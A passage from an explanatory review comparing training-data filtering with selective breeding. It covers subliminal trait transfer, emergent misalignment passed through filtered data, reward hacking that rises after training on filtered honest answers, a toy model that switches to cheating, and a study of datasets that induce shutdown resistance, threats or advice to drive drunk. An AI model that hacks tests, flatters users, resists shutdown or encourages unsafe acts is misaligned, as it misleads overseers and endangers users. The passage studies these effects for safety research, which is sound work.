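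Token filtering worked much better in a test on formatting, where the flagged feature takes up only a few tokens. The researchers tried to stop a model from learning one of five habits: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines or long dashes. Token filtering and reward shaping were the most effective overall, but blocking one habit usually reduced the others too.

The classifiers caused some of these side effects. Several seemed to detect heavily formatted writing in general, so a filter meant for bold text also left out other formatting. Classifiers based on narrower internal features of the model had smaller side effects but reduced the flagged habit less. A developer may therefore have to choose between a filter that removes too much and one that misses part of the behavior.

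Bhalla and colleagues also tried to fix a safety problem caused by their original training data. Some of the preferred answers in the DPO pairs complied with unsafe requests, and training on these pairs made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Reward shaping was the only method tested that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Filtering only keeps a model from learning the unwanted behavior, whereas a stronger penalty can make it refuse more often than it did before. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here, and steering worked well only after the researchers changed how they applied it. A method that suppresses a deliberately planted behavior may therefore fail on a problem that occurs in ordinary training data.

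Earlier training limits what a filter can do. The researchers filtered out examples of fan fiction on questionable themes, but the model still became somewhat more likely to write it. The earlier fine-tuning data contained many more such examples, and other fan fiction in the DPO data may have reinforced this behavior. They also tried to reduce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and reward shaping only returned it to roughly that level. Very strong penalties lowered its accuracy on other tasks without making it less sycophantic.

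### When removal improves conduct and when it costs a skill

If examples of cheating on one task strengthen a generally dishonest persona, removing them should also make the model more honest elsewhere. The security-class comparison suggests this is most likely when the assistant in the examples misbehaves without the user's consent. The benefit will be small if the model rarely misbehaves anyway, or if it has already learned the behavior from other data.

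Filtering is more likely to remove a useful skill when the flagged examples also show how to deal with someone else's misconduct. Opus 4.8 lost practice with dishonest agents and became easier to cheat, much as cotton without its toxin was easier for insects to eat. A filter against stories of AI misconduct can also remove examples of an AI system recognizing a harmful action and rejecting it. A developer can look for this problem by checking whether the assistant misbehaves in the removed examples or responds well to another party's misbehavior.

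Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts of a model bargaining with dishonest suppliers, and the model lies in 200 of them. Dropping all 1,000 removes the lies, but also every example of how to deal with dishonest suppliers. The model should keep more of its bargaining skill if the developer drops only the 200, but this is safe only if training on the other 800 doesn't teach dishonesty. It might, because the same dishonest model wrote them.

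## Traits passed between models through filtered data

Developers often train one model, called the student, on the filtered outputs of another, called the teacher. This is the use of filtering that most resembles selective breeding, because the teacher, like a parent, can pass on traits that the filter doesn't measure.

### Defects that healthy animals carry

Some inherited defects are recessive, meaning they appear only in animals with two copies of a gene variant. Animals with one copy, called carriers, look healthy, so a breeder who culls every affected animal still breeds from carriers.

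Suppose the variant makes up a share q of the gene copies in a herd that mates at random. Then q² of the calves have two copies and 2q(1 - q) are carriers. If the breeder culls all the affected calves, the variant's share in the next generation is:

q(1 - q) / (1 - q²) = q / (1 + q)

After t generations of culling, it is:

q / (1 + tq)

If q starts at 0.1, 1 percent of calves are affected and 18 percent are carriers. Ten generations of culling halve q to 0.05, and affected births fall to 0.25 percent. Halving q again takes 20 more generations, and the next halving takes 40. The decline slows because culling removes only the copies in affected animals. Carriers have 90 percent of the copies when q is 0.1 and 95 percent when it is 0.05.

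Without a DNA test like the one for the halothane variant in pigs, a breeder can still identify a carrier from its offspring. If a carrier bull mates with affected cows, each calf has a 50 percent chance of being affected, so the chance of seven healthy calves in a row is only 1 in 128.

Filtering a teacher model's outputs is like choosing which animals to breed only by looking at them. If the teacher has the flagged behavior, an output that passes the filter can still carry something from the teacher.

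### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that harmless-looking outputs can pass a trait from one model to another, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls. After fine-tuning, it named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

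Preferences also passed through code and written solutions to math problems. In a more worrying experiment, the teacher was a model with emergent misalignment. The student trained on its number sequences became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's (as summarized in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

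A simplified version of the argument uses the inner products that also predict a document's effect on behavior. Suppose the teacher got its trait through a small weight change, D. Let g be the gradient of one of the model's outputs, such as its score for the number 7. The teacher's score then differs from the student's by about g · D. To copy the teacher, the student changes its weights by η(g · D)g, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of the student's change and the teacher's is:

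η(g · D)g · D = η(g · D)²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever output it copies. In a model with two weights, if D is (1, 0) and g is (0.6, 0.8), the student's change is η × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or η(0.36, 0.48). The student has moved partway toward the trait just by learning to score the number 7 as the teacher does.

If the student had started from other weights, its gradient for the number 7 would not be g. The result would no longer be a square and could be negative, so copying the teacher might move the student away from the trait. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The effect is fairly reliable only between models with the same starting weights, and attempts to pass traits between different models have had mixed results. Breeding differs in this respect, because a ram passes on half his genes whichever ewe he mates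 with.

The theorem covers only one very small training step, which may move the student toward the teacher mainly in ways unrelated to owls. It therefore does not show that a student will acquire a noticeable amount of any particular trait. In the owl experiment, the preference came from an instruction, so the teacher's weights had not changed. The proof also assumes that the student copies the teacher's outputs unfiltered, but a filter that chooses among answers changes what the student copies.

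### Faithful paraphrases

Numbers are an unusual kind of training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences whose meaning the teacher model could not choose. They instructed the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano (a small OpenAI model), to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as microscopes and software updates. They discarded paraphrases that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, as well as any containing words related to the animal.

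The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no favorite animal. They then repeated the test for dolphins and eagles, using paraphrases of sentences that insulted the animal. For example, the dolphin-loving teacher had to paraphrase a sentence that called dolphins vicious bullies.

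| Animal the teacher loved | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

*Increase in how often the student named the animal as its favorite, in percentage points, compared with the student of the neutral teacher. The result for owls was not statistically significant.*

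Student models learned to prefer dolphins from a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of text that attacked dolphins. Frequent mentions of the animal do not explain this, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect. Softened insults are also an unlikely explanation, since a third model and a manual check found them in only 0.3 percent of the accepted paraphrases.

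Only two of the five animals had large effects, and owls, which had a strong effect in the experiments with numbers, were not among them. The margins of error cover differences between test questions, but not differences between the students that separate training runs might produce. No person systematically rated the paraphrases, so small differences in meaning could have gone unnoticed.

### The dispute over LoRA

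Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a particular way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to save memory. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, B and A are thin matrices, and α controls the size of the addition. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

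Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with ranks from 1 to 512. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Qwen's default prompt tells the model its name and that it is a helpful assistant. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model:

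| LoRA rank | Default prompt in training and testing | Default prompt in training only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The preference was strongest at middling ranks, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Training had no effect for dolphins at any rank, although they showed the largest effect in the paraphrase experiment on another model. The preference almost disappeared when the researchers tested the student without the prompt it had seen in training. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, did not pass on the preference.

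Much of the preference depended on the word "Qwen" in the prompt. LoRA's addition normally applies to every token, but Nief and colleagues could switch it on or off for each one. Applying it only at "Qwen" restored most of the preference for cats and eagles, while applying it everywhere except that word removed the preference. They think the student uses the name as a cue to imitate the teacher's numbers, and that this imitation also produces the animal preference.

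These results show that subliminal learning is fragile, but calling it an artifact of LoRA overstates the evidence. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all the weights of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results on its models, including those with paraphrases, depend on LoRA. The theorem does not assume LoRA, though the movement it predicts could be too small to notice in a full fine-tuning run.

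Even if this trait transfer is an artifact of LoRA, it would still matter, because many developers use LoRA. They also often keep the same system prompt in training and in use, which favors the effect. Someone who fine-tunes a model with LoRA on its own filtered outputs therefore has some reason to worry. There is much less evidence that a trait would pass this way into a new model trained from random weights, mostly on other text.

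Even when the effect appears, its size varies widely. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, repeated the number experiment on five open models. On average, the probability that a model would name the teacher's animal rose by 3.0 percentage points. It rose by 9.1 points in the largest Qwen model and fell by 0.2 points in the smallest.

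### Finding the text that carries a trait

If a filter cannot detect harmful examples from their content, it could instead use influence functions to estimate their effect on training. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each.

They compared these methods with divergence tokens, which Simon Schrodi and colleagues had identified as the main carriers of the trait. To find them, researchers give the same sequences to teachers with different favorite animals, and each teacher continues them by always choosing the most probable next token. The divergence tokens are those where the teachers' choices differ, about a tenth of the tokens in the test by Weckbecker and colleagues. If the student does not train on those tokens, most of the effect disappears.

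The best influence method sometimes worked very well. When a Qwen model's teacher had a preference for dogs, training on only the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens passed on the preference as strongly as training on all of them. When the teacher had a preference for elephants, the same method separated harmful tokens from harmless ones much less clearly. The two simpler methods, which compare gradients without correcting for curvature, had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

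Removing whole sequences worked less well than removing single tokens, as with medical knowledge. In the model Olmo-3-7B, no method could identify the harmful sequences for two of the three animals. This would make sense if a few tokens scattered over many sequences carry the trait. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why a method worked for one animal and failed for another, so a developer would have to test it again for each model and trait.

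A larger obstacle is that developers must know what to look for before they can use these methods. Influence scores require examples of the behavior, such as a model naming dogs as its favorite animal. Finding divergence tokens requires other teacher models that lack the trait. A developer who suspects a specific problem can supply both, but side effects are often changes nobody thought to check for.

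### Limiting what the student learns

Yanagisawa and colleagues took a different approach, which does not require knowing the trait. They call it liminal training. It adds a penalty to the usual loss, ℓ:

ℓ + λ(t) · KL

KL measures how far the student's predictions have moved from those of the original model, and λ(t) sets the weight of the penalty at time t. The weight stays at its maximum for the first of three passes through the data, then gradually falls to zero, so the student has to stay close to its original behavior early on and can learn more freely later.

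The researchers tested this on math solutions from animal-loving teachers. The table shows the increase over the original model in the probability of naming the animal and in math accuracy, both in percentage points:

| Model | Animal, ordinary training | Animal, liminal training | Math, ordinary training | Math, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
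| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.03 | -0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | -0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |

The penalty reduced the unwanted preference in every model. Three of the five models also learned at least as much math as without it, but Llama-3-8B lost about a fifth of its math gain. Without the penalty, only Gemma-3-4B acquired much of a preference, and almost a third of that preference remained when the penalty was applied.

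A penalty in the first pass protected the student better than one in the last pass, after the student had begun to acquire the preference. In ordinary training, the preference sometimes rose sharply and then disappeared, so a developer who tests only the finished model can miss it. Paraphrasing the data and freezing the model's early layers worked less consistently than the penalty.

Liminal training also worked on a visible trait. When students learned math from solutions written in French, the penalty kept them answering English questions in English while they retained much of the improvement in math. However, the penalty does not distinguish harmful traits from useful ones, and it will interfere if a student needs to change a great deal early in training to learn its task.

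Egan and colleagues try to identify the trait. Their method is a little like identifying a carrier bull by examining his calves. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the student on each, and compare the resulting weight changes. A coding dataset and a poetry dataset should teach different skills, but if the teacher has a bias toward owls, both should shift the student toward owls by about the same amount.

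The method averages the weight changes and divides each direction by how much it varied between datasets. In matrix form, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to:

C⁻¹d

The estimate is C⁻¹d, where d is the average weight change and C is the matrix of variances and covariances of the weight changes across datasets. The selection gradient, β = P⁻¹S, has the same form. Suppose the average change is 1 in the direction of the trait and 3 in the direction of a skill, with variances of 0.1 and 9. Dividing each change by its variance gives 10 for the trait and 0.33 for the skill, so the estimate is almost entirely in the direction of the trait, although the skill accounted for most of the average change.

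A researcher can then exaggerate this direction and see what the model does. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, student models with the direction exaggerated began to mention the teacher's favorite animal where it did not belong. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

The method always finds some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. A harmless habit that appears in all the datasets, such as using short sentences, could look like a hidden trait until someone inspects it. The method can also miss a trait that helps with the tasks. For example, a willingness to cheat might be strongest in the datasets where cheating helps, which would make it hard to separate from skill. Animal preferences are easier to detect because no task requires them.

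### Honest answers that increased cheating

A filter can also miss something that any reader could see. In 2025 researchers had GPT-4o-mini solve coding problems that each came with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass all the tests only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which is a form of reward hacking. The researchers encouraged this by telling it to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it added them in 28 percent of its answers.

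The researchers collected ten answers to each problem, used a judge to remove the hacks, and checked the remaining data by hand. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more than the original, and almost as often as a model trained conventionally on hacks alone.

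The effect depended on leaving the instruction out of the training prompts. When the researchers kept it in, the same kind of filtered data reduced hacking. Leaving it out had the reverse effect of inoculation prompting, because the model learned to behave as the instruction had previously made it behave, even when the instruction was absent.

The filter checked only the final code. In the reasoning before the code, half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one of the tests was wrong. Training on these answers made both the reasoning and the honest code more likely. On a new problem, the model's reasoning was then more likely to discuss passing the tests, and the model sometimes hacked them.

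A commenter on the results suggested that the filter itself might have added to the effect. The model hacks on problems that invite hacking, and the filter discards those answers, so the remaining answers come mostly from problems where a hack makes little sense. On those problems, a model inclined to hack may only talk about it. The data would then teach the model to talk about hacking, but include no examples where it had reason to hack and did not. The researchers answered that ten attempts per problem often left at least one honest answer, even where hacks were common. That weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because such problems could still have supplied fewer answers than the others.

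Subliminal learning probably explains only part of the result. When the researchers fine-tuned several other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, all of them hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it, though the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. Since subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model, most of the effect in the other models probably came from the visible reasoning.

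The researchers found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that it explains why leading models hack. But developers sometimes generate training data with a special instruction and then leave that instruction out of the training prompts. When they do, a filter should check the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Filtering in several rounds

Developers can repeat the cycle, using each student as the next teacher. Suppose 10 percent of a model's outputs are bad and the filter removes 80 percent of those. Out of 100 outputs, 2 bad and 90 good ones remain, so the bad share falls to 2 / 92, or 2.2 percent. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, a second round lowers the share to 0.4 percent.

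Filtering reduces bad outputs much faster than culling reduces a recessive defect, because the filter removes the same proportion of bad outputs however rare they become. Each round of filtering divides the ratio of bad to good outputs by five.

Suppose 10 percent of outputs are bad, and a trait that the filter ignores appears in 90 percent of the bad outputs and 30 percent of the good ones. The trait starts in 36 percent of all outputs (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30). As the filter removes bad outputs, that share falls to 31.3 percent and then 30.3 percent. It can't fall below 30 percent, because once only good outputs remain, the filter has nothing left to remove.

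The forecast for bad outputs is itself optimistic if the model learns the tendency behind them. Suppose 40 percent of a model's outputs begin with thoughts of cheating, and a quarter of those end in cheating. That again makes 10 percent bad. The filter removes 80 percent of the cheating but keeps most of the outputs in which the model thought about cheating and then behaved. If the next model copies how often the thoughts occur, and still acts on a quarter of them, cheating hardly declines:

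| Rounds of filtering | Bad outputs, if the model copies its data exactly | Outputs with the ignored trait | Bad outputs, if the model learns the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 31.3% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 30.3% | 7.5% |

Outputs with honest endings act like genetic carriers, passing on a tendency to cheat even though they don't end in cheating. In the first round, only 2.2 percent of the filtered outputs contain cheating, but a model trained on them cheats 8.7 percent of the time. A developer can find out whether the tendency was passed on by testing the new model instead of just inspecting its training data.

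Damien Ferbach and colleagues worked out a general theory of this kind of cycle in 2024. In their theory, people or a scoring rule repeatedly choose the best of several outputs, and each new model trains on the winners. If there are many outputs to choose from, the probability of an output x changes in each round according to:

p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / average of e^r

The reward, r(x), measures how much the judges like the output. The average of e^r rises as long as e^r varies among the outputs, and eventually only the outputs with the highest possible reward remain. The filter in the example follows the same rule, with e^r five times as high for good outputs as for bad ones.

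The rule multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs by the same number, so their ratio never changes. A trait that the judges ignore therefore ends up as common as it was at the start among the best outputs, which is why the trait in the example stopped at 30 percent. The theory assumes that each new model reproduces its data perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues also showed that mixing real data into every round can keep the process stable.

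Breeding can produce new variation, whereas under the formula for outputs, an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Recombination puts together gene variants from different ancestors, and mutation occasionally creates new ones. Suppose a trait depends on 20 separate genes, and the favorable variant of each makes up half the copies. Only about one sperm or egg cell in a million would carry all 20 favorable variants, so a small herd may never have produced one. Selection and recombination can still make the full set common after some generations.

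Soubki and colleagues found the same limit in an exact simulation of reinforcement learning with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded only quality and varied how closely an unrewarded trait went with it. The trait became more common when it went with good answers and less common when it went with poor ones, but it could not spread if no answer had it.

Because a language model uses the same weights for all its answers, what it learns from good answers in two rounds of filtering can help it write a third that appeared in neither, much as recombination can produce new combinations of gene variants. But chance can also remove useful kinds of answers. If one kind has a probability of 1 percent, a batch of 100 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and the next model is then not trained on any. Small breeding populations lose rare gene variants in the same way.

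### How unrewarded traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not keep the ratio between equally good answers constant. In the toy model from Geodesic, each answer has a score that determines its probability, and each update changes the score in proportion to:

p × (r - average reward)

Here p is the answer's current probability and r is its reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger increase because the model produces it more often during training. Its probability therefore grows relative to the other's, and Geodesic proves that this continues throughout training if the updates are very small and involve no randomness.

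This changes the forecast for the ignored trait. Suppose a model has three possible answers: a bad one with a probability of 10 percent, a good one with the trait at 27 percent, and a good one without it at 63 percent. The trait again appears in 30 percent of good answers. Under Geodesic's rule, with a judge that is indifferent to the trait, that share falls to about 12 percent by the time the bad answer's probability has fallen to 0.4 percent. With the same judge, a trait that started in 70 percent of good answers would rise to about 88 percent.

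With real training batches, a model practices some answers before others by chance. Geodesic simulated models that started out equally likely to give either of two equally rewarded answers, and different runs ended up favoring different answers. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced this variation. If developers filter a model's outputs before reinforcement learning, a small side effect could therefore grow or vanish for reasons unrelated to the filter.

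The unrewarded trait can also be a motive. In another version of the toy model, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking succeeded equally often during training, but only the aligned one led to good behavior elsewhere. Whichever was more common at the start came to dominate. A developer who watched only the rewards during training could not have told apart runs with different outcomes.

When the flagged behavior gets a higher reward than the alternative, making it rare at the start of training only delays it. Geodesic gave honest work an average reward of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80 percent of the tasks honestly, and gave cheating a reward of 1. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the model learned to work honestly first. With enough further training, it switched to cheating, because only cheating could increase its reward.

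Arguments about which traits will spread have mostly been qualitative. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organizations proposed a quantitative method called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they tested on several reinforcement learning setups. It aims to measure how much each training pressure contributes to a trait's rise or fall. Soubki and colleagues can account for a change in a trait after an update, but a developer who wants to prevent the change needs to know which part of the training caused it.

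The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as reasoning about how to earn reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a simpler model. A trick for one kind of task improves only when the model being trained practices that task or a similar one, while reasoning about the grader can improve with practice on any task. As developers add kinds of tasks, the general strategy gets more practice than any single trick. In the simpler model, the conclusion depends on the general strategy carrying over well between tasks, and on it having an advantage in skill or improving quickly enough to gain one.

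A developer who filters out every training task of a flagged kind and fills the gap with more of the remaining kinds makes the training less varied. If the prediction is right, this should slightly weaken the pressure toward reward-seeking and strengthen habits that suit particular tasks, even if the dropped tasks had nothing to do with either.

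## Forecasting side effects: the record in breeding and in machine learning

Breeders started checking their forecasts of correlated responses in the 1950s and found that their forecasting formula was more accurate for the next generation than for the tenth. Machine-learning researchers have only recently begun to check their forecasts of side effects. Most of their tests add examples of a behavior during fine-tuning, and very few compare a forecast with the result of filtering the training data.

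### Tests of the breeders' formula

Fruit flies are convenient for such tests because they breed within about two weeks and have bristles that researchers can count. Clayton and colleagues (1957) selected flies for the number of bristles on the abdomen and also counted the bristles on the side of the thorax. Lines selected in the same way ended up with different numbers of thorax bristles. The formula predicts the average over many such lines, so the side effect in a single line may be well above or below the forecast.

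In 1966 Bohren, Hill and Robertson explained why selecting on one trait can change a second trait more, or less, than expected from an experiment that selects on the second trait and measures the first. The genetic covariance between two traits is a sum over many genes, some of which raise both traits while others raise one and lower the other. Selection on the first trait quickly changes the frequencies of the genes that matter most to that trait, while selection on the second acts on a different set, so the covariance changes differently in the two experiments. They concluded that asymmetric responses should be more common than symmetric ones, and that long-term forecasts require knowing which genes produce the covariance.

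Suppose one group of genes contributes 0.5 to the covariance and another contributes -0.4, for a total of 0.1. If selection halves the first contribution and leaves the second unchanged, the total becomes -0.15, so a forecast based on the original total has the wrong sign. Gromko's simulations, published in 1995, showed that chance also matters more when a correlation is the sum of opposing effects, because each small group of parents carries a slightly different sample of the genes. In 1988, Sheridan compared estimated genetic parameters with the results of published selection experiments and found that the two often disagreed.

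### Rabbits, prawns and control populations

A breeder who compares this year's animals with those of ten years ago is also comparing different feed, weather and staff. To avoid this, breeders can keep a control population, a group from the same stock that they breed without selection. They can also use frozen embryos as the control, because a living population can change by chance over the generations.

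In *Correlated Response on Growth Traits and Their Variabilities to Selection*, Peiró, Quirino and colleagues (2021) used frozen embryos to check the effects of ten generations of selecting rabbits for ovulation rate, the number of eggs released. Ovulation rate rose by 0.13 eggs per generation, but litters did not get larger, because fewer embryos survived until birth. Crowding in the womb might also have made the young rabbits lighter, so the researchers looked for a side effect on growth.

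The frozen embryos came from 45 females and 10 males of the original population. The researchers thawed them, bred from the resulting rabbits, and raised the offspring alongside the tenth selected generation. They also estimated the genetic change in a second way, from pedigrees and about 20,000 weight records:

| Trait | Change estimated from pedigrees | Selected rabbits compared with controls | Smallest difference that would count |
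|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 28 days | +23 g | -20 g | 50 g |
| Weight at 63 days | +112 g | -70 g | 170 g |
| Growth between those ages | +79 g | -80 g | 130 g |

*The pedigree figures are the published changes per generation multiplied by ten.*

Peiró and colleagues concluded that selection had no relevant effect on growth, because they had decided to disregard differences below 10 percent of the control average. The selected rabbits still gained about 80 grams less than the controls, with a 95 percent interval of 40 to 130 grams. The pedigree estimate was in the opposite direction, which is unsurprising because the genetic correlation between ovulation rate and growth was poorly known, at 0.28 with an interval from -0.12 to 0.63. Even this large experiment could only rule out a big side effect, and could not establish the direction of a small one.

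A strong genetic correlation need not produce a side effect. In the same rabbits, ovulation rate had a genetic correlation of 0.62 with how far a rabbit's weight at 63 days differed from its litter's average. But the heritability of that difference was close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change, and the researchers found almost none.

*Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase* (Nguyen, Trinh and Nguyen, 2017) covers eight generations of giant freshwater prawns in Vietnam. Breeders had raised the prawns' harvest weight by about 7 percent per generation. The genetic correlation between weight and survival was only -0.10 (standard error 0.09), so the formula predicted little change in survival. The estimated genetic difference in survival between selected and control prawns was at most about 0.1 percent of the average.

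In the raw data for 2015, 44.4 percent of the selected prawns survived in the ponds, compared with 31.6 percent of the controls. Ponds, disease and other conditions can cause such differences, and the researchers tried to remove these effects with a statistical model. But the model also included a separate term for whether a prawn came from the selected or control line, which could have absorbed part of a real genetic difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that selection did not harm survival than that it had no effect on survival.

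The selected prawns also had an 18 percent higher survival rate than the offspring of wild prawns from the Mekong. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to domestication, because the selected prawns and the control group hardly differed in their estimated breeding values for survival. Without that control group, a breeder might have credited selection for growth.

The control for a filter is a comparison model trained on the unfiltered data. A saved copy of a model's weights works much like a frozen embryo, because a developer can return to it years later and train it again.

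### A search for surprising side effects

The largest test of whether people can foresee side effects in machine learning comes from Transluce, an AI research organization. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but cause behavior a reader would not expect. Earlier researchers had found only dozens of such datasets, by accident or by hand.

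They chose eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and writing as if from the nineteenth century. Their main search method was itself a kind of selective breeding:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turns each description into about 150 questions and answers.
2. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on each dataset and measure the behavior.
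3. The descriptions with the best scores become parents, and a language model makes a small change to each to produce the next generation.

The score gave far more weight to looking natural and being hard to predict than to the strength of the side effect. A second method used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite ordinary answers so that they would induce the behavior. Two other methods, based on subliminal learning, used a teacher model that had the behavior to write or select harmless-looking data.

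The search produced 9,119 candidates. Because a search can favor datasets that its own judges score wrongly, the researchers scored the candidates again with stronger models that the search had not used. They kept 6,575 datasets that still raised the behavior above its normal rate. Of these, 72 percent also had the intended effect on all five other models they tested. The share was 53 percent among datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors had predicted.

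In one such dataset, people ask how to use up a rotisserie chicken or how to explain carrying the one in addition, and an assistant gives ordinary advice. A model fine-tuned on this data told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. In testing, 27 of its 80 answers showed at least some sign of encouraging drunk driving.

The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of the eight behaviors each one would cause. Four failed an attention check, leaving 168 predictions about 64 datasets. Many datasets turned out to cause several behaviors, so Ye and colleagues counted any of them as correct, which raised the score for random guessing to 50 percent. The table also gives the scores for the target behavior alone, and the result of giving the same answer every time:

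| Forecaster | Named the target behavior | Named any behavior the dataset caused |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | 67% |

*The last row follows from the published counts.*

Always answering "resists shutdown" would have scored slightly better than the researchers did, though nobody had told them how common that effect was. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave this answer when it missed the target, and that answer accounts for most of the increase from 57 to 86 percent. The 57 percent is therefore better evidence that the model could connect a particular dataset with a particular effect. Larger models were not consistently better at this.

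These percentages do not measure how often an ordinary filter would surprise a developer, because the search favored datasets that were hard to predict and the study used equal numbers from four levels of difficulty. The study also trained a finished model on additional data rather than removing data as a filter does.

A later version of the collection covers 18 behaviors. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned new models on 540 of its datasets, and only 66 percent of those datasets met the same standard for their target behavior again. The researchers had picked datasets with high scores, and some of those scores were high partly by luck. Among the datasets that did cause their target behavior again, 96 percent also caused at least one other behavior, with an average of four others.

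### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

Researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 to estimate, before any fine-tuning, how training data will shift a model's traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. A developer starts with a description of a trait, such as flattery, and collects answers that show it and others that do not. The persona vector is the model's average internal activity for the first group minus its average for the second.

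The developer then compares each training answer with the model's normal behavior. If v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, the projection difference is:

(a_data - a_model) · v

Here a_data is the internal activity for the training answer and a_model is the activity for the model's own answer. If the training answers score 0.9 for flattery along v and the model's own answers score 0.2, the difference is 0.7, and training should make the model more flattering. This difference is very close to a selection differential, and it likewise measures the data, not how much of the difference the model will learn.

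A persona vector is useful for forecasting only if it still represents the same trait as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early in pretraining could still shift traits in the finished model. But a direction found with one dataset can fail with another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. The second model became more misaligned, although removing its own direction had made it less misaligned.

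*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that steering with these vectors during training to prevent a trait also affected how models responded to harmful requests. In most cases the models became safer, but steering a Llama model on sycophancy gave a less favorable result. Each setting had only one run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a more direct simulation of fine-tuning. They averaged a model's internal activity over the training examples to get h, then added it to the activity a while the original model answered test questions:

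a + αh

The factor α sets how strongly the data influences the answers. The researchers tested this on datasets that seemed harmless but came from attempts to promote a particular animal, place or person. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one as its favorite:

| Favorite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
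| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

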